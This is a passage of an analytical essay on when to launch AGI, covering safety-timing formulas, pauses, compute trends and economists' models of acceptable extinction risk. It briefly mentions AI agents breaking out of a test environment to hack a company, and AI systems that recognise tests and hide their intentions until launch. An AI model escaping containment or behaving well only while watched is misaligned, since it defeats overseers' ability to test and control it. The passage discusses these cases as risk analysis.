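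Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts overestimate performance on real work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicate and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing.

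Even with a large error in the horizon estimate, AGI would arrive well before Hanson's deadline. If the true horizon were 41 times shorter than 27 hours, or about 40 minutes, and doubled only once a year, it would still reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, before the end of 2038. If turning such systems into AGI took another 20 years, and governments added a 10-year pause, AGI would arrive around 2068, almost three decades before Hanson's central date of 2097.

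The demographic argument therefore gives no reason to rush to avoid a delay of a few years. It does count against a ban lasting most of a century, and it would also matter if AI progress stalled for decades.

Better estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find would do the most to narrow the dispute over premise 1, because that rate determines whether income levels off at about twice or more than seven times its present level. Economists could look at fields where the number of researchers has fallen worldwide and check whether progress slowed in proportion. Evidence on births will take longer, because women now in their early twenties will not finish having children until the 2040s.

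The effect of AI should show up sooner. Researchers could track how much human time a given amount of scientific progress takes, counting laboratory work and clinical trials as well as software. If that time fell by 7% a year or more for a decade across most fields, while AI was still short of AGI, premise 1 would look much weaker. If it fell quickly in software but hardly at all in medicine or engineering, the bottlenecks would be real, and Hanson's forecast of a long pause in innovation would be easier to believe.

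## One bet, or a choice of when to bet?

If AGI becomes possible decades before the demographic deadline, humanity may be able to choose when to launch it. Developers who could launch an AGI this year could normally work on its safety for another year first, so the question is how long they should wait.

### The timing rule

As before, p is the launch risk. Let k be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces p, and let h be the yearly background risk. The aim is to maximize the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

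Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about k × p. It also brings a chance h of dying before the launch, but this matters only if the launch would have gone well, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

k × p > h × (1 − p)

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at

p = h/(h + k).

If the launch risk starts at p0 and falls steadily, it reaches this level after

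t = (1/k) × ln(p0 × (h + k)/h)

years. If it starts below this level, waiting only makes things worse.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate, k, of 20% a year. The right value of h, the yearly risk while waiting, depends on whose survival counts. For people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, h is about 1/40, or 2.5%. The best launch risk is then 0.025/0.225, or 11%, which takes 7.5 years to reach. Someone who counts only human extinction, and puts its risk at 0.1% a year, should wait 23 years, until the launch risk is 0.5%.

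| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance that a person alive now survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| 23 | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.002% | 29% | 95% |

Both views favour some delay, but they differ on whether to wait 7.5 or 23 years, because the longer wait raises humanity's chance by 9 percentage points and lowers the average living person's by 18.

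The speed of safety work affects the length of the wait in a less obvious way:

| Yearly rate at which launch risk falls (k) | Best wait, counting individual deaths | Best wait, counting only extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | None | 103 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 65 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 11 years |

When individual deaths count, very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

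The rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch and treats every safe launch as equally good. It also assumes that safety work keeps removing the same share of the remaining risk, although researchers probably solve the easiest problems first. If developers spend the wait making their systems more powerful rather than safer, the launch risk might not fall at all.

### Binder's and Bostrom's results

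Binder's 2021 model applies this rule to humanity as a whole. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. In his model, if the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous AGI remains, because it would otherwise die out eventually.

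He also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its yearly risk of destruction at 1%, under the rule it should launch at a risk of about 9%. A new safety technique could then increase the danger to everyone by making AGI safe enough for that government to launch but not yet safe enough for humanity. This is a worry if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first.

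Bostrom applies similar reasoning to individual lives, but also counts the years people live while they wait. In terms of his yearly death rates before and after AGI, m0 and m1, the best launch risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). His formulas give these results for a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 20% a year:

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
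|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 3% discount rate | 8.3 years | 10% |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 5.8 years | 16% |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 6.8 years | 13% |

The adjustments that changed his build-or-never results so much make little difference here. In most of the cases he tried, the best delay is less than ten years. When the initial risk is low, launching immediately is usually best. Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow but still useful.

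### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and then very slow progress indefinitely.

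Under the timing rule, safety progress that starts fast and then slows favours a short pause, but this depends on counting individual deaths. Suppose the launch risk is 50% when AGI is ready. Safety work halves it in six months, cuts the remaining risk by a third over the next year, and then cuts it by 5% a year. After 18 months the risk is about 17%. Someone who counts individual deaths should launch then, because at the slower rate waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 33%. Someone who counts only extinction should wait about 43 more years, until the risk is 2%.

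In many of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up the arrival of AGI so that the most productive period of safety work starts earlier. But he assumes the size of the speed-up in safety work rather than measuring it, and the advice is risky if that speed-up doesn't happen.

It also assumes that an AGI is harmless until its developers launch it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes AI agents that worked together to break out of their test environment and hack a real company. A more capable system might cause a catastrophe while researchers were still studying it.

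### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers can learn how dangerous their system is. In another model, Bostrom supposes that they start out considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time.

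Even one such test would move the risk estimate from 50%, the average of the seven risks, to about 20% after a pass or about 80% after a failure. The best policy is to keep working until the evidence is good enough and then launch, which usually means launching within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. Testing helps in every scenario he considers, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by preventing a dangerous one.

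The main weakness is the assumption that dangerous systems usually fail tests. An AI that hides its intentions might recognise a test and behave well until after the launch. Suppose half of all systems would cause a catastrophe, and these pass nine times out of ten, while safe systems always pass. A pass then lowers the estimated risk only from 50% to 47%. Bostrom notes that tests are also useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

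### What a closing window would change

The window can be added to the timing rule as a yearly chance c that AGI becomes impossible to build or launch. If stagnation is worth a fraction s of success, the best launch risk becomes

p = (h + c × (1 − s))/(h + c + k).

The table counts only extinction, at 0.1% a year, and assumes stagnation is worth a tenth as much as success. As before, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 20% a year.

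| Yearly chance that the window closes (c) | Best launch risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 23 years |
| 1% | 5% | 12 years |
| 2% | 9% | 9 years |
| 5% | 18% | 5 years |
| 10% | 30% | 2.5 years |
| 25% | 50% | None |

Even a small chance that the window will close shortens the wait a lot. But launching immediately is best only if that chance reaches about 25% a year, which would mean the window stays open for another four years on average.

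If people knew exactly when the window would close, they would have even less reason to hurry. With ten years left, safety work could reduce the launch risk from 50% to about 7%. A window of one generation, as in the strictest versions of the stagnation argument, would still leave time for most of the safety work. Launching now makes sense only if the window is about to close or safety work is achieving very little.

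### Pauses that never end

A pause might itself end the opportunity to build AGI. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years without setting a date for lifting the restrictions. His estimate includes restrictions that might eventually end, so it is not the chance of a permanent ban.

He describes three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or they could allow AI in principle but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He thinks something similar happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since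 1990.

Other moratoriums ended quickly. Barnett lists the 1974 pause in research that combines DNA from different organisms and the 2014 pause in experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These are partial counterexamples to Hanson's claim that bodies with the power to hold back a big change never later allow it, though neither technology would have changed the world as much as AGI.

AI may resemble nuclear power more than DNA research, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Barnett doubts that developers could provide such proof within decades, since a system might hide its aims even from people who examine it closely. This is a strong objection to requiring proof, but regulators could instead set an acceptable level of risk, as they do for aircraft and medicines.

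Barnett also argues that a long pause would be very hard to enforce. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though the rewards for being one are much smaller. Meanwhile, the cost of training AI would keep falling. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips about ten times more expensive might delay AI progress by only a decade. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

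This conclusion depends on progress continuing during the pause. A treaty that also restricted chip production and research into algorithms, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft partly does, would slow the fall in costs, but it would need to control more people.

The two worries also trade off against each other. If countries can easily break a pause, it is unlikely to last forever, but the least careful developer may reach AGI first. Making everyone obey the pause would keep careless developers from launching, but the pause could then last forever.

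### Surplus computing power and rivals

A pause can also create danger later. If it stops developers from training larger models but lets others keep making chips and improving algorithms, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms about triple what each unit of computing power can achieve each year. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, developers could have almost a hundred times as much effective computing power at the end as at the start.

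Barnett thinks fear of such a jump could make governments reluctant to lift the pause at all. But the figure of a hundred is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. Governments could also raise the limits gradually. The problem would be worst if a pause covered only training and ended all at once.

Rivals are harder to deal with. Suppose a careful developer thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a rival will launch first, and that the rival's launch would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. In the window formula, the rival's launch counts as the window closing, which leaves a world worth half as much as success. The risk at which it is best to launch rises from 0.5% to 25%, and the wait shrinks from 23 years to about three and a half. If the rival reasons the same way, both will launch at a risk that neither would accept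 without a competitor.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause that might deal with this. A leading developer could use its head start for safety work, which needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but such leads now last only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military or let other countries overtake the one that paused. A worldwide ban could stop everyone, but if it became permanent, AI development could not continue anywhere. He suggests a more limited arrangement: the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

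An agreement could also fail in ways that make the rivalry worse. He warns that countries might cheat in secret or accuse one another of cheating, and that even a failed campaign for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value. These risks are reasons to plan inspections before a pause starts, but they do not show that an unrestrained race would be safer.

### The computing boom

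Another argument for a window comes from computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this argument "this decade or bust" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that nobody knows how much computing power AGI will need, but developers are increasing the amount they use unusually fast, so they are more likely to reach the required level during this boom than in any later period of similar length.

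He thinks much of the increase comes from one-time gains. Companies that used to spend a million dollars on a model may be spending $100 billion or even $1 trillion on a computing cluster by 2030, and cannot spend much more than that. Engineers have redesigned general-purpose chips for AI, and most of the best technical researchers will soon be working in the field. If all this does not produce AGI, he expects a "long, slow slog".

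Benjamin Todd makes a similar case in the 80,000 Hours article, which he first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. AI chips already use about half of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity, so their production cannot keep growing much longer by taking capacity from phones. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need extremely complex machines from a single company, ASML. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by about 50% a year instead of tripling.

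At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of about six. *Slowdown After 2028* considers the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It concludes that repeating this decade's growth in computing power for that stage would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first.

Growth in AI computing power has eased so far, but not sharply. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. OpenAI's plans imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, compared with threefold between 2023 and 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster.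 It rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Construction may even speed up next year. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, forecast about 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, and count more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage of construction on just 40 sites. They add that the shortage could move to chips, where Todd expects the bottleneck. Growth could also slow because larger data centres take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. A slowdown around 2030 therefore remains plausible, but the evidence from 2026 cannot confirm it.

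Even if the slowdown comes, it would not rule out transformative AI. Todd expects progress to slow gradually and gives about a 30% chance to a middle scenario in which transformative AI arrives after the boom but before 2036. Slower progress might also give safety researchers more time to catch up.

A pause would not necessarily waste the boom either. Aschenbrenner describes limits on how much companies can spend and how far engineers can specialise chips, and these limits do not expire on a particular date. If developers stopped for five years at today's level, most of the remaining increase in computing would still be available afterwards. They could lose it if investors gave up on AI, chip factories closed, or the pause lasted so long that the economy began to shrink. But the computing argument is mainly a forecast of when AGI will arrive if nobody pauses, and it gives little reason to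 think that developers would lose the chance to build AGI after a short pause.

It gives even less reason to launch quickly once AGI exists. By then developers would already have the computing power they needed, and a slowdown in chip production would not take it away.

### Pauses with conditions

Many of these problems are smaller if a pause starts only when AI reaches a specified level of danger. For example, governments could require a developer to stop once a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. The developer could continue after showing that it had controlled the risk.

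Such a pause would come later than an immediate ban, when researchers have more capable systems to study and the public has clearer evidence of danger. It would also be easier to agree on, because no company would have to stop anything it is already doing. The extra time could matter most if AI would otherwise go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a few months. Stopping for two years at that point would give people many times longer to check the AI's work before relying on it.

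The conditions are hard to choose. If the limit is too high, or if a model becomes dangerous between tests, the pause comes too late. If the conditions for restarting are too strict, the pause can become permanent for the reasons Barnett gives. Bostrom agrees that rules based on safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but thinks it could be hard to define the standards precisely enough.

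An expiry date would prevent a permanent pause, but it could also allow a launch before the system was safe. One compromise is to let the pause lapse after two years unless governments vote to renew it, and to require them to publish the test results behind each renewal. Those who wanted to extend the pause would then have to show that the launch was still too risky and that more time was likely to reduce the risk.

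## How much risk economists' models accept for faster growth

Suppose AGI would make everyone ten times richer but might kill everyone when first used. To decide how much risk is acceptable, economists compare how much the extra income would improve people's lives with how much their lives are already worth to them. The answer depends mainly on how fast extra income loses value as people get richer.

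### What a tenfold rise in income is worth

Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion. If c is a person's yearly consumption (what they spend on goods and services), their well-being is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + ln c when γ = 1. The coefficient γ measures risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if it is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3. Bostrom applied a function of the same form to years of life, with a much lower coefficient of 0.26.

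People with these coefficients would value everyday gambles fairly similarly. A job with equal chances of paying $50,000 or $100,000 a year is worth the same as a guaranteed salary of about $70,700 at γ = 1, $66,700 at γ = 2 and $63,200 at γ = 3.

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as 0. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, bases it on how much Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Typical estimates value the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times average consumption. If today's consumption is 1, today's well-being is then 6 whatever the coefficient, and higher incomes are worth this much:

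| γ | Today | Ten times richer | A hundred times richer | Infinitely rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 10.61 | No limit |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 6.99 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.50 | 6.5 |

A tenfold rise in income therefore improves life by 38%, 15% or 8%. If S is well-being today and W is well-being at the higher income, the break-even formula 1 − S/W gives acceptable risks of 28%, 13% and 7.6% respectively.

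When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even explosive growth adds little. At γ = 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the highest well-being that money could buy, so infinite wealth would justify a risk of death of at most one in seven, or 14%. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

This function extrapolates far from the choices people make about small risks at ordinary incomes. At γ = 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,100. Many people live on less and want to go on living, so the function cannot be right at low incomes. Nobody has tested it at incomes a hundred times today's level.

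### Buying growth with a yearly risk

In his first model, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it, but also carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. One more year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10% divided by 1%, or ten years' consumption. It is worth six today, and this figure rises with income, because richer people have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. Society should stop when it reaches ten:

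| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls to five years' consumption, which is below the value of a year of life, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever coefficient is right. Jones chose both risks only for illustration. At γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using the AI, so the model is of little practical use unless someone can estimate the risk quite precisely.

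He also points out that poorer people have more to gain. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept up to a 29% risk for infinite wealth, twice the average person's limit. A decision based on American incomes may therefore be too cautious for much of the world, although the function is least reliable at low incomes.

### A single launch

Jones's other model is closer to the AGI bet. The whole risk comes at launch, and the survivors enjoy 10% growth instead of 2%. He discounts future well-being by 2% a year, half of it for the normal death rate. He then adds two possible benefits, infinite consumption from the first day and a halving of the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks worth taking:

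| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the risk limits are lower for faster growth alone than for a sudden tenfold rise in income, partly because the world without AI is also getting richer. At 2% growth a year, it would be ten times richer in about 115 years.

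When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than higher income. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra income but not of extra years, since each new year is as good as the last. Halving the death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so an endless stream of good years is worth 66.7 of today's years instead of 50. That would justify a 25% risk even if income never changed. In these models, then, a large gamble is justified only if AGI brings medical benefits, and someone who expects only faster growth should be quite cautious.

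Discounting the future less makes the contrast sharper. In one of Jones's examples with infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve. The 91% depends heavily on Jones's assumptions. He chose discount rates that make the future after AI count for eleven times as many years as the future without it, and the population grows because deaths fall while the birth rate stays the same. When he instead fixes the number of births and doubles everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk is 50%. Much of the benefit in both examples goes to people who would not otherwise exist, so a person-affecting view would not count it.

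Jones does not consider waiting while safety improves. A follow-up essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added a choice of pauses. A coding error affected its original results, and the corrected results, from August 2025, show that some pause is best in certain cases.

### Why another model allows only 0.28%

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. If AI takes over and shares human goals, they think growth could reach 20% to 30%, because the economy could expand as fast as computing power.

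They also consider more ways for AI to go wrong. It might not care about people at all. It might pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. It might also serve people well for decades until the side effects of growth kill them, or stop working when they can no longer live without it. Some of these disasters come immediately and others much later, so Growiec and Prettner ask both how likely an immediate extinction may be and how soon a certain extinction may come. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, a planner acting for the good of society would accept:

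| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest chance of immediate extinction | Earliest date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Their preferred coefficient is 1.5. At that level the planner would also refuse AI if the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption. At 0.7 the result reverses, because well-being has no ceiling and grows faster than the planner discounts it. Success is then infinitely valuable, so any chance of it outweighs extinction. Jones finds the same kind of result at γ = 1 or below and calls it unappealing.

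Their limits are far below Jones's because of how they value life, not because of risk aversion. They treat life as worth no more than death at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People who valued their lives that highly would pay far more for safer cars and jobs than people actually do.

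Putting Jones's value of life into their comparison, with the same growth and discount rates, gives very different limits on immediate extinction:

| γ | With Growiec and Prettner's value of life | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that almost no risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their results because the function assumes that people's wish for steady consumption over time also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

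### If the alternative is stagnation

Both models assume that income keeps growing without AGI, which is just what the stagnation argument denies. Setting that growth to zero in Jones's launch model shows how much difference the premise makes. A less extreme case uses his model of a shrinking population, in which ideas get harder to find and income gradually levels off at 1.9 times its present level. If AGI brings 10% growth and leaves death rates unchanged, the highest acceptable risks are:

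| γ | 2% growth without AGI | Growth that fades out | No growth from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 41% | 44% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

Stagnation makes a real difference to the acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3, but it does not justify a risk anywhere near 50%. Income alone cannot make success worth ten times as much as stagnation, as in the earlier examples, because at γ = 2 no amount of money can make life more than a sixth better than it is today. The highest acceptable risk rises above 14% only if AGI brings something besides income, or if stagnation makes life worse. If AGI halves the death rate as well as bringing 10% growth, the limit is 34%. If Thiel is right that stagnation leads to tyranny, and that tyranny halves the value of life, infinite wealth would justify a risk of up to 57% even without longer lives.

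The premise matters most to people who care about the distant future. If growth continues at 2%, people will eventually get close to the ceiling without AGI, so a patient planner has little reason to gamble. If income never rises again, they will never get there. At γ = 2, the limits are:

| Yearly discount rate, including deaths | 2% growth without AGI | No growth, ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 12% |
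| 0.5% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 14% |

For the most patient planner in the table, permanent stagnation multiplies the acceptable risk by more than 25. A temporary halt like the one Hanson expects has a smaller effect. If growth stopped for 300 years and then resumed at 2%, that planner would accept a risk of about 4%.

### Paying to reduce the risk

These limits are calculated for a fixed level of danger, but society can also spend money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI regardless and asks how much to spend on safety. He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to fight it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

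How much to spend on safety then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best budget is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Even this small reduction justifies the spending in the model, without counting future generations, because Jones places such a high value on the lives saved.

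The result depends heavily on his guesses about how effective the spending is. If each year's spending removed only a fifth as much risk, or if the original risk were 0.1%, the best budget would be zero. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* contains even larger figures. At γ = 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At higher values of γ, it would give up nearly everything. But these calculations assume that the payment removes the danger completely, so they measure the value of safety and don't estimate how much money researchers could use well.

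*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what safety research might achieve in limited time. Its scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control of it. A regulator wants to cap the risk at about 1% a month and delay progress by no more than a year, so that no rival can catch up.

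To stay under the cap, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. If research goes as well as expected, this would take about 17 months with all of the developer's computing power. The regulator's deadline allows 30 months for everything, including development. Gan's solution does safety research first and then repeats the original development schedule. Because the developer's computing power quadruples each year, the delayed schedule needs a smaller share of it, which leaves more for further safety work.

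Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the total risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. If research is as productive as expected, another version of the plan reduces that loss to 4.1%. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it falls short of the minimum, the regulator has to give up either the cap or the deadline.

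Whether an 8% risk is acceptable depends on who is right about stagnation. At γ = 2 and Jones's 2% discount rate, this risk is too high if growth would otherwise continue at 2%, acceptable if growth would stop at once, and close to the limit if growth would fade out gradually. The 75% risk of going at full speed is far too high in all three cases.

### Whether growth itself makes the world safer

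In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner challenge the assumption that society must trade safety for growth. They start from the idea that some stages of technology are dangerous, for example when people can engineer viruses but cannot yet stop them. If such a stage carries a 0.2% risk of extinction a year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 10% to 5%. If the risk never falls towards zero, humanity eventually dies out however fast technology advances, so faster progress does not lower its chance of lasting survival.

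Wealth can also make people more careful. As they get richer, they have more to lose and each dollar matters less to them, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. The yearly danger then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, this saves humanity only if γ is above 1. Well-being then has a ceiling, which leads a rich society to pay for safety and also leads Jones's planner to refuse a risky AI.

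In the economists' example, the yearly risk to humanity's survival is 0.1% today, and its chance of surviving in the long run is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so a launch risk above about 1.1% would outweigh the benefit. An AGI that removed all future danger at once would raise the chance of survival to 100%, which would justify a launch risk of up to 35% if waiting could not make the launch safer.

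This reasoning works best for background risk. With a one-off danger such as launch risk, moving faster may only bring the same danger sooner, and stopping completely is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in that case. They also assume in their main results that governments respond to danger as well as they can, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. Part of the benefit of growth in their model comes from the strict safety rules that a richer society would adopt.

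According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objected that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version the danger comes from consumption, when new technology is the more likely cause. In the 2024 model, the danger rises with technology unless society gives up some consumption for safety, and its authors think this answers him. It answers his objection about causes but leaves open whether governments would make such sacrifices.

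Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. They criticise models in which a stagnant world is perfectly safe. Jones's launch model is one of these, but a background risk is easy to add. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, explains that a constant yearly risk of extinction acts like a higher discount rate, since people may not live to enjoy the future.

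Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and γ = 2. With 2% growth as the alternative to AGI, the acceptable launch risk is about 5% if AGI leaves the background risk unchanged and 10% if AGI removes it. With zero growth as the alternative, the limits are 12% and 16%. But Growiec and Prettner warn that AGI could also increase the background risk, for instance by designing deadly viruses.

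## Whether expected value should decide a bet that could end everything

Jones's planner values income and life differently from Growiec and Prettner's, but both planners pick the option with the highest expected value. Someone who refuses a gamble may think the prize is worth less than it seems, or may agree about the prize but deny that expected value should decide whether to risk everything.

### Doubling the Earth

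Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to let expected value decide a bet that could end everything. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Cowen (2022) offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian, felt "very strongly" that people should be risk-neutral about total welfare. He was willing to play repeatedly, with the main caveat that the two Earths had to be out of each other's reach, since otherwise humanity might have settled the second one anyway. When Cowen asked what chance this left of anything surviving, he replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

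Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 times its starting value, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. The entire average comes from the roughly 1-in-840 case where there are 1,024 Earths. After fifty rounds the expected value is 2.7 times its starting value, and the chance of survival is about two in a quadrillion.

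FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the judge's description of him as a man willing to flip a coin over the existence of life on Earth. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson connects this willingness to what happened at FTX, writing that Bankman-Fried took any gamble that looked good on average, even with his customers' savings. That is a reason to be wary of people who reason this way, but it doesn't show that his answer to Cowen was wrong, because the customers' money was not his to gamble at any odds.

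One round of Cowen's game is the AGI bet with S = 1, W = 2 and a launch risk of 49%, just below the break-even risk of 50%. Someone who maximizes expected value could still refuse it. If value grew only with the square root of the number of Earths, a second Earth would make the world 1.41 times as good, and the break-even risk would be 29%.

It is harder to explain why a second Earth should be worth less than the first. Bankman-Fried also thought that donated money keeps its value as the sums grow, because the world's problems are so large. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, replies that a charity's first million dollars usually does more good than its tenth. But this argument covers only money. The existence of the first Earth would not make people on a second any less happy.

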